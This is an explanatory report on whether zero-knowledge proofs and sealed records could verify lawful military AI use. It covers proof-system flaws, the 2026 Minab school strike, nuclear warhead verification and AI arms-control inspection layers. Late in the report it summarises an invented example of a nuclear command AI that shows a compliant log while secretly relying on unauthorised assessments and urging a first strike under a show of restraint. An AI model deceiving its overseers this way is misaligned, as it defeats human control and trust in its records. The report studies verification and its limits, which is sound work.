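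A proof system can also impose too many conditions. *zkFuzz* (2025) describes an error in RISC Zero, a widely used proof system, that made it silently reject valid calculations. A force using a system with such an error could be unable to prove a true statement about a strike. If a missing proof counts against the force under the treaty, the force needs a way to appeal, such as showing the record to a trusted inspector.

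### Errors in the challenges

The Fiat-Shamir method, which replaces the verifier's random challenges with hashes, is secure only if each hash covers everything the prover could otherwise adjust. OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) reports that six proof systems didn't always hash the public claim, such as the stated output, before generating the challenges, so a prover could get false claims accepted. The six include Jolt and Expander, on which developers have built the neural-network systems Jolt Atlas and zkPyTorch. Hashing the complete claim before generating any challenge fixes the flaw. In 2023 the maintainers of gnark, another widely used proof library, fixed a related error by changing the order in the same way.

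These were programming errors, but in 2025 researchers published an attack that works even when programmers follow the standard recipe, provided that the prover can choose a specially constructed computation. In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, Schneier considers the result important in theory, but finds the situations it requires highly contrived and doesn't expect practical attacks.

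An ordinary recognition network is not such a computation. Keeping the architecture private would increase the danger, because the suspected party could choose an unusual program and hide it from the verifier. A treaty could limit the risk by allowing only standard layer types and requiring a proof that the hidden network contains nothing else.

### Leaked and stolen keys

In systems with a secret setup, such as Hermes' Seal, anyone who kept the setup's random numbers could forge proofs. If several parties run the setup together, each contributes a random number, and a forger would need all of them. A treaty body that takes part in the setup and deletes its own number can then rely on the keys it produces, even if every state kept its number.

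The setup can also fail even if no one steals its secret. In 2018 the cryptographer Ariel Gabizon noticed that the setup for Zcash's first proof system had published some values it should have left out, and that these values made it possible to forge proofs. The developers replaced the proof system that October. A military force that discovered such a flaw would have to generate new keys and prove its old statements again. It could also switch to a system that needs no secret setup.

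A thief who steals a signing key can approve orders or models in someone else's name. The standard remedy is to revoke the key by announcing that nobody should accept it any longer. Baker and colleagues point out that revocation is a common function, so a stolen key need not create a permanent weakness. They consider it particularly important for the keys that chip designers use to approve updates. A thief with one of those keys could get every drone that uses the chip to accept altered software.

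Revocation works less well for old records because, as with a captured drone's key, a thief can backdate a signature. Suppose someone steals the officer's key on May 10 and the force notices on June 2. The thief can't have forged any order whose hash the treaty body received before May 10. If the hash first arrives after June 2, the signature proves nothing, whatever the order's date. For hashes received between those dates, investigators need other evidence, such as the film of the operator's hands.

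The force could also falsely report its key stolen to disown an unlawful order. A treaty could discourage this by treating every signature as the force's own until it reports the theft. This is harsh on an honest force that notices a theft late, but it gives all forces a reason to guard their keys and check them often.

### Records that must last for decades

Military records may need to stay checkable for 30 years or more, and cryptography can weaken in that time. RSA, a common signature method, is secure only while nobody can split a very large number into its two prime factors. Researchers factored a 512-bit challenge number in 1999 and an 829-bit one in 2020, and PostQuantum.com reported that the record was broken twice in September 2026. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has disallowed new signatures with 1,024-bit keys since the end of 2013. Current systems generally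 use at least 2,048 bits, but a record signed decades ago with a 1,024-bit key is no longer good evidence by itself.

Those records were set on ordinary computers. A large quantum computer, which nobody has yet built, could factor numbers of any practical length using a method Peter Shor published in 1994. The same method would break elliptic-curve cryptography, on which many signatures, commitments and proofs depend. Hashes would hold up much better. Finding data that match a given SHA-256 hash takes about 2²⁵⁶ attempts on an ordinary computer and about 2¹²⁸ steps with the best known quantum method, which is still far out of reach.

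Breaking a commitment needn't expose what it hides. A small example shows why. Let the commitment to a message *m* with the random number *r* be

*c* = 2ᵐ × 3ʳ, keeping only the remainder after division by 23

If an officer commits to "approved", written as *m* = 1, with *r* = 5, the commitment is 3, because 3⁵ leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23, and 2 × 13 = 26 leaves 3. But "refused", written as *m* = 0, also gives 3 if *r* = 1. An enemy with unlimited computing power would find both possibilities and still not know which one the officer meant.

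But the officer could now cheat by opening the commitment as "refused". To find the second solution, the officer has to work out that 3 is the remainder of 2⁸. This is easy with such small numbers, but ordinary computers can't do the equivalent for the elliptic curves in real systems. A quantum computer could, and commitments of this type would then stop binding their owner, although the old secrets would stay hidden.

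| Tool | Could a quantum computer forge new ones? | Could it expose old secrets? |
|---|---|---|
| RSA and elliptic-curve signatures | Yes | No, they contain none |
| Elliptic-curve commitments like the one above | Yes, by opening them to different data | No |
| Zero-knowledge proofs that use such commitments | Yes | Usually not, but this depends on the system |
| Hash commitments with a long random number | Not by any known method | Not by any known method |
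| Data encrypted with RSA or elliptic-curve keys | Does not apply | Yes |

Encrypted data are the most urgent concern, because an enemy can record a drone's encrypted video today and decrypt it once it has a quantum computer. Forgery of proofs and signatures is less urgent because it doesn't work retroactively. If the treaty body received a proof in 2026, nobody could have forged it with a computer built in 2040.

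Xia and colleagues consider hash-based proof systems plausibly resistant to quantum computers. They describe lattice-based systems, which rely on a geometric problem, as an emerging alternative. Most provers for large models belong to a family that often uses elliptic-curve commitments. But the commitment is largely independent of the rest of the proof, so developers can replace it without starting again.

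Signatures designed to resist quantum computers are already available. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology approved one standard based on lattices and another based on hashes. The smallest signature in the lattice standard takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature. Over the 100-kilobit-per-second link assumed earlier, a drone would need about 0.2 seconds to send one. That is acceptable for an order to attack, but signing every camera image this way would be wasteful.

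A force can also protect records made with older methods, as long as it acts before anyone breaks those methods. For a signed order, it can hash the order and signature together and deposit the hash with the treaty body. The deposit later shows that the signature existed before anyone could have forged it.

An elliptic-curve commitment needs more care. Depositing a hash of *c* would fix only the number 3 in the example, and the officer could still open it to either message. The force has to make a new hash commitment to the message and the random number, and prove that they match the old commitment while the old one is still binding. It has to repeat this whenever a method starts to look weak, so someone has to remain responsible for the archive long after the drone has left service.

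## What does a valid proof leave open about lawful use of force?

Even if the keys are secure and the mathematics is correct, a military can produce valid proofs about an unlawful attack. Whether an attack was lawful depends partly on the quality of the information behind it, the civilian harm the attackers expected, and whether someone who could have stopped it had the time and knowledge to decide. The strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab on February 28, 2026 is a good test of how many of these factors a proof can cover.

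### The Minab strike

A missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school on the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, while children were in class. UN investigators counted 157 dead, 123 of them children (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). Iranian state media gave higher figures. The missile was a Tomahawk, which only the United States fired in that war. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of U.S. Central Command, acknowledged in May that the Pentagon's own inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

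In September the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that US forces had carried out the strike and that it was a war crime. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would apply. According to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), the mission concluded that US forces knew of a substantial risk that the building was civilian and attacked without adequately checking. The New Indian Express' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) notes that the Trump administration had not directly accepted blame. O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that the Pentagon still hadn't released its findings as of November 26.

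Most accounts of the cause come from unnamed officials, who told reporters that old intelligence listed the site as a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard (Egypt Independent). Three sources told CNN that, for the sake of "expediency", staff had ignored repeated warnings in their target-preparation software to recheck the intelligence (The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*). The UN mission gave a somewhat different account, finding that the US had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site.

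The role of AI is even less clear. US forces planned strikes with the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources. The Pentagon's unreleased review reportedly lists reliance on Maven among the causes, along with outdated intelligence and cuts to staff who work to prevent civilian harm (International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026)). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people.

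Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's language model Claude at the time. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). The same month, the administration told a federal court that it had used Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company, in strikes on Iran (Akram-Boshar, *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran*, 2026). No public evidence shows what either model contributed to the choice of the school.

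### False inputs

A proof of inference shows that *f*(*W*, *x*) = *y*, and this equation holds however old the image *x* is. Newer satellite images of the Minab site showed walls and a separate entrance that had not been there before, according to Semafor. If a recognition model had labelled an earlier image "military compound", the label might have fit the image but been wrong about the building, and a proof of that inference would still have been valid.

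A signed date on the image would at least show its age. The force could then prove that the newest image in the target's file was less than 30 days old at the time of the strike, unless the site's images were outdated. But staff also have to compare the new image with the old one. Semafor's military experts said it was unclear whether anyone had requested such a comparison.

The engagement record that Gubrud and Altmann proposed starts just before the choice of target. That would have been too late to capture the failures behind the Minab strike, which went back years, according to an official quoted by Egypt Independent. To trace them, the military would also have to seal the target's file whenever an analyst changed it. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school. A hash chain over the file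 could show when someone added the note and whether it was still there when an officer approved the target.

An enemy can also deceive a working sensor. If it parks an inflatable missile launcher by the road, the drone's camera signs a genuine image, version 4.2 labels it "missile launcher" and the officer approves the strike. All the proofs are valid. Camouflage can also make the system miss real targets. A Ukrainian drone specialist told Air Force Times that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. In Pentagon data published in 2024, Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, and under 30% in conditions such as bad weather, compared with 84% for human analysts. Newer models probably do better, but a proof of inference would have been valid for Maven's wrong identifications too.

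Even an accurate model can produce mostly false labels when real targets are rare. Suppose 1% of the vehicles in an area are missile launchers, and the model recognises 95% of them but also mistakes 3% of other vehicles for launchers. Among 10,000 vehicles, it would label 95 launchers correctly and 297 other vehicles wrongly. About three-quarters of its "missile launcher" labels would be false, yet the force could prove that the approved model had produced each label. A score of 0.91 therefore doesn't mean a 91% chance that the vehicle is a launcher.

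### Legal rules that don't fit into equations

Some rules are easy to prove. Let *p* be the target's position, *Z* the approved area, and *t*_x, *t*_a and *t*_f the times of the image, the approval and the shot. The force can commit to these values and prove that

*p* ∈ *Z*, *t*_a < *t*_f and *t*_f − *t*_x ≤ 30 days

This takes only a few comparisons, so the proof could be as fast as those of Hermes' Seal.

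The main rules that protect civilians are harder to express. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) describes their basis in Additional Protocol I. Article 48 requires forces to distinguish between civilians and combatants, Article 51 prohibits indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks, and Article 57 requires precautions to spare civilians. The principle of distinction is also customary law, so it binds even states that are not party to the protocol, such as the United States.

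| Rule | What a force could prove | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | The target was on the approved list, and the model's score was above the threshold | Whether the building was a military target that day |
| Proportionality | The staff's estimate of civilian deaths was below a set limit | Whether the estimate was reasonable and the military gain justified it |
| Feasible precautions | The newest image was recent, and someone had dealt with every warning | Whether the staff could have checked more |

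Proportionality looks as if it might fit into an equation. An attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". One could write the permitted case as

*h* ≤ *ka*

where *h* is the expected harm, *a* is the military advantage and *k* is the amount of harm that one unit of advantage can justify. But there is no agreed unit for military advantage and no agreed value for *k*. A force could choose its own numbers and prove that they satisfy the inequality, which would show little more than that it had followed its own policy. False inputs matter here too. If the file on the Minab site described only a naval base, the staff may have set *h* close to zero, and the attack would then have passed for almost any *k*.

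Which precautions are feasible depends on the circumstances. A crew that sees a launcher about to fire may have seconds to decide. The Minab school was a fixed building, and the attackers chose the day the war began, so they presumably had more time to check. Human Rights Watch's *Middle East conflict attacks on civilians and harms to children must end* (2026) concluded within a month that the US appeared not to have taken all feasible precautions. Additional Protocol I also requires attackers to presume, when in doubt, that a school is not in military use. A program can check whether a file contains the word "school", but it can't determine how much evidence should remove that doubt.

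The choice of weapon can matter as much as the choice of target. The UN mission also examined a strike the same day on a sports complex in Lamerd. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, explains that the mission considered the strike disproportionate because of the weapon, a missile that scatters fragments over a wide area. Central Command denies striking Lamerd that day. Whoever fired the missile, a proof that it had reached its approved coordinates wouldn't show whether a weapon with a smaller effect would have been enough.

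A rule can be objectionable even when compliance with it is easy to prove. Human Rights Watch wants a treaty to ban weapons that select people by sensor data such as weight, heat or sound, because it believes this violates human dignity. A condition like "the heat signature matches profile 12" is ideal for a zero-knowledge proof. A military that wanted provable compliance might therefore come to prefer the kind of rule that Human Rights Watch considers unacceptable.

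### Approval without a real decision

A signature doesn't show whether the officer read the file, which matters most when strikes come quickly. O'Connor reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. That is one every 86 seconds on average, though many people worked in parallel and had probably prepared some targets in advance. If 20 teams had shared the work, each would have had about 29 minutes per target. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence and that mistakes are therefore inevitable.

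Records of what happened on the screen would be more useful than the signature alone. Suppose an officer opens a target's file at 09:12:04. At 09:12:06 the software warns that the images are out of date. The officer dismisses the warning at 09:12:08 and signs at 09:12:15. From those times, an investigator can tell that the officer signed eleven seconds after opening the file and dismissed the warning within two seconds. The military could also give a zero-knowledge proof that no officer had approved more than, say, ten targets an hour, without revealing the targets.

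An officer can formally meet such limits by leaving a file open while doing something else. More time also doesn't help much if the file is wrong. Semafor reports that reviewers who had only the outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site in Minab was military. A careful officer might have studied that file for an hour and still approved the strike.

Human Rights Watch divides meaningful human control into decision-making, technological and operational components. Proofs are best suited to operational limits, such as where and when a weapon may attack. For decision-making, sealed records can show what information was available to the officer and for how long, but not whether the officer understood it or felt free to refuse.

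### What records could have settled at Minab

For Minab, the useful records would have come from the targeting software and its databases as well as from the missile launch. If US forces had sealed all of them at the time, investigators could have used them as follows:

| Question | What sealed records or proofs could have shown |
|---|---|
| Did a US missile hit the school? | Whether a missile launched that morning had the school's coordinates |
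| Was the intended target a base or a commander? | What the target's file stated, but not whether it was true |
| Did an AI model recommend the site? | Which models processed the file, and what they returned |
| How old were the images? | The date of every image in the file |
| Did anyone see the warnings? | Which accounts received them, when, and whether someone dismissed them |
| Who approved the strike? | Whose key signed, and how long the file had been open |
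| Could staff have checked further? | Which newer images and notes were available |
| Was the attack reckless? | Evidence for a court to weigh, but no answer |

The records of the warnings could matter a great deal for the last question. The UN mission's finding of recklessness depends on US forces having been aware of the risk. If the approving officer had dismissed a warning about that site, the finding would be stronger. If the warnings had gone only to an analyst in another office, the officer would have a better defence, and responsibility might lie with whoever designed the process.

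Vendors would benefit from such records too. Palantir could support its denial with a record of what Maven displayed, and Anthropic could learn whether Claude had processed the file. A proof like FlashProve's could show that a particular model produced a particular answer, but not what the staff did with that answer.

But the main obstacle at Minab so far has been a lack of disclosure, and cryptography doesn't force anyone to disclose anything. A U.S. official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, according to Egypt Independent, and members of Congress demanded them in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg reported that the review had been all but finished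 for months and that advisers to Pentagon chief Hegseth had told staff it would not be released until after the November elections, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The UN investigators wrote to Washington three times and got no reply, Shalev reports.

Sealed records would have stopped anyone from quietly rewriting the target's file during those months. But to get answers, outsiders would also have needed a law or treaty that set a deadline and let them draw conclusions from silence.

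### Clearer facts or false assurance?

Supporters of cryptographic proof can point out that it would narrow a dispute to the relevant facts. If the US had deposited a hash of every missile launch record with an outside body, it could support its denial that it hit the sports complex in Lamerd by proving that none of that day's records contained the complex's coordinates. To offer that proof after hitting the complex, it would have had to omit or falsify a launch record, which would be riskier than issuing a false denial.

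In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, but when US Navy investigators examined data tapes from the ship's combat system, they found that the aircraft had been climbing. The investigators could establish from the tapes what the instruments had recorded, but not why the crew had misread the situation.

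Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up such errors. Lewis thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. Sealed records would make such checks easier, because investigators could compare thousands of attacks without wondering whether units had altered their files. A force could also prove summary figures to a legislature, such as the share of warnings that officers had dismissed.

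The critics worry that a valid proof can lend authority to a poor rule. A spokesperson could truthfully announce that a mathematical proof showed the force had followed its targeting procedure. Many listeners would take this to mean that the attack was lawful, even if the procedure allowed the use of ten-year-old images. A force might also put its effort into whatever it had to prove. Lewis says militaries rarely ask for features in AI tools that would help prevent civilian harm, and having to prove that they followed their existing procedure would give them no new reason to ask.

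Proofs could also shift blame onto the person whose key was used to sign. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs a crash. Press reports on Minab also implicate people who maintained the intelligence, cut the civilian-harm staff and decided to move on despite the warnings. Few of them would have signed the final order. Horvitz and colleagues point out that the Pentagon's 2020 principles make personnel responsible for developing and deploying AI as well as using it, so a record that starts with the operator covers only part of that responsibility.

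The military could also require the analyst who last checked the target, the official who accepted the software and the commander who set the pace of strikes to sign their own decisions. The record could then link these to the final order. This would make it harder to single out the operator, though a long list of names might also let each person claim that someone else made the real decision.

The concern about false assurance applies more to proofs than to sealed records, because a zero-knowledge proof answers only a question someone wrote beforehand. An investigator who opens a full record can notice a problem nobody thought to ask about, such as an ignored note. After a strike that killed civilians, a force should therefore open the record to a cleared, independent investigator and use proofs mainly to inform people who can't see the secrets.

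### Who writes the statement?

The choice of statement can decide the result. Here are two that a force might offer to prove about an attack like the one on Minab:

- The target was on the approved list, and an authorised officer signed the order before the launch.
- The newest image was less than 30 days old, no warning was outstanding, and nobody had labelled the site as a school in any of three named databases.

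If the press accounts are right, the Minab strike would probably have satisfied the first statement and failed the second. A force that can choose which one to prove will prefer the first. It could also wait until after an attack and then pick whichever true statement sounds best, so the wording has to be public and fixed in advance. Military lawyers could draft it with outside experts on civilian harm, and allies or a legislature could approve it. Programmers would then have to show that the equations match the approved wording, because few lawyers can check this themselves.

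The thirty-day limit in the second statement is arbitrary. A school can open in an empty building within a week, and an attack based on a 31-day-old image may still be lawful. The Decoder reports a suggestion that software could compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for human review. If a label on a public map blocked an attack automatically, an enemy could protect its depots by labelling them as schools. A missing proof should therefore lead to an investigation, and investigators should still be able to examine an attack that has a valid proof.

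### Victims and courts

A zero-knowledge proof would be of little use to a family in Minab today. US forces have published no cryptographic commitments for the family to check, and the family has no right to request a proof. The family also has few legal options. The Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the US government over wrongful deaths, excludes claims that arise in a foreign country. The government can also ask a court to withhold evidence as a state secret, and the United States is not a member of the International Criminal Court.

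Proofs could still help with secrecy if a court heard a case. A government that refused to produce a target's file could instead prove facts about it, such as the date of the newest image or the number of warnings. The judge might then be able to continue without seeing the secret material. An expert would have to explain the statement and confirm that the software was sound. Even two or three proven facts would help an international body such as the UN mission, whose three letters went unanswered. Rona argues that the mission could have said more to make its case convincing, and evidence from inside the targeting process would have helped it do so.

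A criminal trial needs more than this. If prosecutors charged an officer because a proof showed that the officer's key had approved the strike, the defence would want to know what was on the screen, which warnings it displayed and how many other targets were waiting. A zero-knowledge proof hides all of that by design, so the court would have to give the officer's lawyers the full record, in closed session if necessary, and the sealed hash to check it against.

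## Could rival states use such proofs to check each other's military AI?

Rival states could use cryptographic proofs to check each other's declarations about their military AI, but a proof can't reveal a weapon or model that a state didn't declare. Nuclear arms control has the same problem, and researchers in that field have worked on proofs between adversaries since about 2012.

Treaties between Washington and Moscow limited missiles, submarines and bombers, which satellites and inspectors can count. They didn't track individual warheads. To count those, an inspector would have to tell a real warhead from a dummy without learning its design. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) describes the usual solution, an information barrier, which is a device that measures the warhead's secret properties but shows the inspector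 only a green or red light. The host worries that the device will leak secrets, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged it.

### Comparing warheads without seeing them

Two years later the same three researchers published a method that avoids measuring the secret, in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). It compares each warhead with a reference, such as one inspectors have picked from a deployed missile. A source sends neutrons through the warhead into an array of small tubes, where they leave visible bubbles. The warhead stops some neutrons, so the bubble counts would normally form an image like an X-ray and reveal the design. To prevent this, the host privately exposes the tubes to neutrons beforehand, until they hold the reverse of the reference warhead's image. The image and its reverse add up to the same total in every tube.

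Suppose the two sides have agreed on a total of 5,000 bubbles. One tube would collect 1,800 behind the reference warhead, so the host preloads it with 3,200. A genuine warhead then brings the count to 5,000, while a substitute that lets through enough neutrons for 2,100 bubbles brings it to 5,300. The counts vary randomly, with a standard deviation equal to the square root of the average, here about 71. The substitute's reading is therefore about four standard deviations too high, and a genuine warhead would produce a reading that high by chance roughly once in 90,000 measurements.

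The random variation must not reveal the secret either. If the host could preload exactly 3,200 bubbles every time, only the warhead's 1,800 would vary, with a standard deviation of 42. An inspector who saw enough readings could measure that deviation and square it to get about 1,800. But the preload also comes from neutrons and varies in the same way, so the total of 5,000 has a standard deviation of 71 regardless of how many bubbles come from the warhead.

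A dishonest host could preload 2,900 bubbles to match the substitute. The host therefore has to bring two preloaded sets, and the inspector decides at random which one to use on the reference warhead and which on the item under inspection:

| Inspector's choice | Reference warhead | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| The one the host hoped for | 3,200 + 1,800 = 5,000 | 2,900 + 2,100 = 5,000 |
| The opposite | 2,900 + 1,800 = 4,700 | 3,200 + 2,100 = 5,300 |

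The host has a 50% chance of escaping in one round, but only about a 3% chance of escaping in all five rounds of a series. Ben's coin toss with the coloured balls works the same way.

### Experiments since 2014

In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) tested the method on two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel. With a total of about 1,200 bubbles per detector, an arrangement identical to the reference gave only random scatter around that total. The detectors clearly exposed three of four altered arrangements. The result was less clear for the fourth, in which an aluminium cube replaced a steel one, because a genuine item would produce readings that unusual about 1.3% of the time.

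More neutrons would settle such doubtful cases. In the one-tube example, the substitute's discrepancy would be about four standard deviations with a total of 5,000, compared with about two with a total of 1,200.

A panel at Sandia National Laboratories, which helps develop US nuclear weapons, found the method promising but saw several weaknesses. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015), in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*, point out that the method shows only that the items are alike. Unless the inspector has good reason to believe the reference is a real warhead, all the items could be empty containers. A failed test can also leak the secret, because any reading other than the agreed total reveals something about the preload. If the neutron source never came on, the inspector would see the entire preload.

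*A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser and Goldston, 2015) suggests a way to prevent leaks. After the test, someone photographs the detectors but leaves the film undeveloped, so that it serves as a physical commitment. The host then examines the detectors in private and releases them only if they contain no secret. If they are released, the inspector compares them with the developed photographs.

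Other groups have tried different measurements. In *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, Engel and Danagoulian (2019) put a filter of unknown composition in the beam, so that inspectors could measure only the warhead and the filter together. In *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement*, Sweany, Marleau and colleagues (2025) showed an imaging system that accepted a matching object and rejected a different one.

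The newest experiment deals with trust in the equipment. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, built a counter from about 500 large, ordinary electronic parts, with no software and no microchips that could hide a backdoor. It counts neutrons only in time windows that the two sides agreed on. One window covers an energy at which uranium-235, the isotope used in weapons, absorbs neutrons strongly, and the other covers an energy at which it doesn't. The ratio of the two counts was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for a fake made of depleted uranium, a difference of six standard deviations.

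These were flat plates, much simpler than a warhead, and the researchers haven't yet tested the counter against a fake with the right material in the wrong shape. Kowitt and colleagues also note that no state has yet tried to confirm, under a treaty, that another has dismantled its warheads. The method has not been used in practice after twelve years of development, which is a reason to doubt that an equivalent for AI will come quickly.

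### The warhead passport

Treaty partners would also want to know where each warhead is and what has happened to it. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) proposes a "passport" for each warhead, made of cryptographic commitments and zero-knowledge proofs. The design follows a 2021 policy report from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, and the center's team showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023.

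1. Whenever someone moves, repairs or dismantles a warhead, its owner records the time, place, status, parts, operation and people responsible. The record also contains the hash of the warhead's previous entry.
2. The owner sends the other state a commitment to the record, along with a proof that the change followed the treaty's rules. The rules might require that a train journey take between 72 and 80 hours, or that dismantling happen only at certain sites.
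3. The other state checks the proof and stores the commitment. It can't tell which warhead the entry concerns, or even how many warheads there are.
4. At agreed intervals, it picks some commitments and asks the owner to open particular fields, such as the place and the operation.

If a blizzard delays a train by a day, the owner can't prove that the journey met the limit. The owner instead flags an exception and explains it, and a joint commission can investigate. The use-of-force schemes could adopt the same procedure for a jammed link or a damaged disk, so that an honest force could explain why a proof is missing.

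Each record goes through both SHA-256, an American standard, and a Russian hash function. Cheating would require breaking both, so neither state has to trust the other's hash function. Using both makes the proofs slow to produce. On a server with 64 gigabytes of memory, preparing and making one took about 37 minutes, although checking it took less than 25 milliseconds. At 10,000 updates a day, the two states together would need about 260 such servers running constantly. Perry and Zhukov expect a hash function designed for zero-knowledge proofs to reduce the work dramatically, but each government would have to accept it.

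The passport depends on each state entering truthful data in its database. Perry and Zhukov argue that both states already keep accurate inventories because a false one could lead them to lose track of a weapon, and because foreign intelligence might notice the inconsistencies. This argument is reasonable for warheads, which number in the thousands and which no state wants to lose. It is much weaker for cheap drones, because losing track of a hundred of them would cause an army only record-keeping problems.

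### What carries over to AI

A force could keep a similar passport for each registered drone. One entry would record that version 4.2 replaced version 4.1 and include a proof that 4.2 was on a list of models that had passed the agreed tests. The random choice after a commitment also applies here, as does the comparison with a reference. For a model, the reference would be the commitment that the force published at approval.

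Models are in some ways easier to compare than warheads, because two copies of the same weights are identical to the last bit, while two warheads differ slightly in manufacture. A force can also check its own proof before sending it, so it can catch a faulty one before it leaks anything. It can show the proof to other countries too. Marleau and colleagues note that warhead inspections also need this, because both sides may want to convince third parties that they didn't fake the result together.

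A warhead test measures the weapon itself, whereas a proof about a model concerns numbers that the owner supplies. Fujimoto and Benz consider this the central difficulty in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. The SS-20 and SS-25 missiles gave off different patterns of neutrons, which experts on both sides could measure against an objective standard. AI has no equivalent measurement that would expose a dangerous system before it did harm. Researchers are trying to infer a model's behaviour from its internal calculations, but Fujimoto and Benz don't think these methods yet provide evidence that all experts would accept.

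They also warn that records can look compliant when the model isn't. In their invented example, a nuclear command AI displays a complete log of authentications and an ally's confirmation. Internally, it discounts that confirmation and relies on unauthorised threat assessments, and it recommends a first strike while appearing to urge restraint. Sealing such a log would preserve a misleading account. A proof of inference would confirm that the approved model produced the recommendation, but it wouldn't reveal that the model itself was at fault.

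How much this matters depends on what the treaty regulates. If it forbids models that might escalate a war, states would have to verify how a model will behave in situations that haven't occurred, and no proof or measurement can currently do that. If it requires a human to order every attack, states can largely ignore the model's reasoning and examine the officer's command and the weapon's response. This rule is much easier to verify, though it wouldn't stop an officer from simply following a bad recommendation.

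Fujimoto and Benz compare AI with biological weapons, which states banned in 1972 without any formal system of verification. Decades of negotiation haven't produced such a system, partly because the same research serves medicine and weapons, and because so many laboratories can do it. Fujimoto and Benz suspect that AI is even harder to verify. For now, they see more promise in confidence-building measures, in which states share information about their military AI without agreeing to limits.

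### Declared and undeclared work

Glaser and Goldston separate two tasks in nuclear verification. Inspectors have to check that declared warheads are genuine and within the limit, and that no secret ones exist. The 2014 method deals only with declared warheads. Baker and colleagues make the same division for AI. A state has to show that its declared uses of computing followed the rules, and that it has no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres.

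A proof can be excellent evidence about work a state has declared. If a treaty limited a model's error rate on civilian vehicles, a state could prove that its declared model met the limit without revealing the weights. It could not prove that it had no undeclared model, because that would require a complete list of the places where one could be, which cryptography can't supply.

Baker and colleagues propose six ways to gather evidence, which they call layers because each should be able to work if the others fail:

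| Layer | What it examines | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Records that the chips keep of their own work | The chips' suppliers may be untrustworthy |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power use and similar signals | Inspectors need trusted computers to check the results |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
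| Interviews | Inconsistencies in what staff say | Accomplices may lie well |
| National intelligence | Intercepts, informants and hacking | Other countries can't easily confirm the findings |

None of the six layers depends on a zero-knowledge proof. Such a proof could supplement them by showing that a declared model has a required property, once other evidence has established that the declaration is true. Baker and colleagues think that states could eventually become confident in a system built on the six layers, but that a cheating state could probably get around the chip-based and sensor-based ones until research advances considerably.

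Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use "zero-knowledge" more loosely. They apply it to a tamper-resistant processor that monitors an AI chip and reports only whether the chip is doing permitted work, and to an AI inspector that both states trust and that reveals only its conclusions. Neither is a zero-knowledge proof in the cryptographic sense, because the verifier has to trust a device or a model instead of checking the mathematics. Scher and Thiergart consider many of the ideal technical methods not yet feasible, but argue that states can often substitute greater access, such as letting foreign inspectors into their data centres to count chips and install cameras.

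Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, dispute the view in recent policy studies that zero-knowledge proofs, though promising, are impractical for the largest models. They focus on rules that classify models as high-impact by the total computing used in training, a figure for which regulators currently have to rely on companies' own reports. If such proofs are practical, a state could prove how it had trained a declared model, but other states still could not check models it had not declared.

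### Watching data centres from outside

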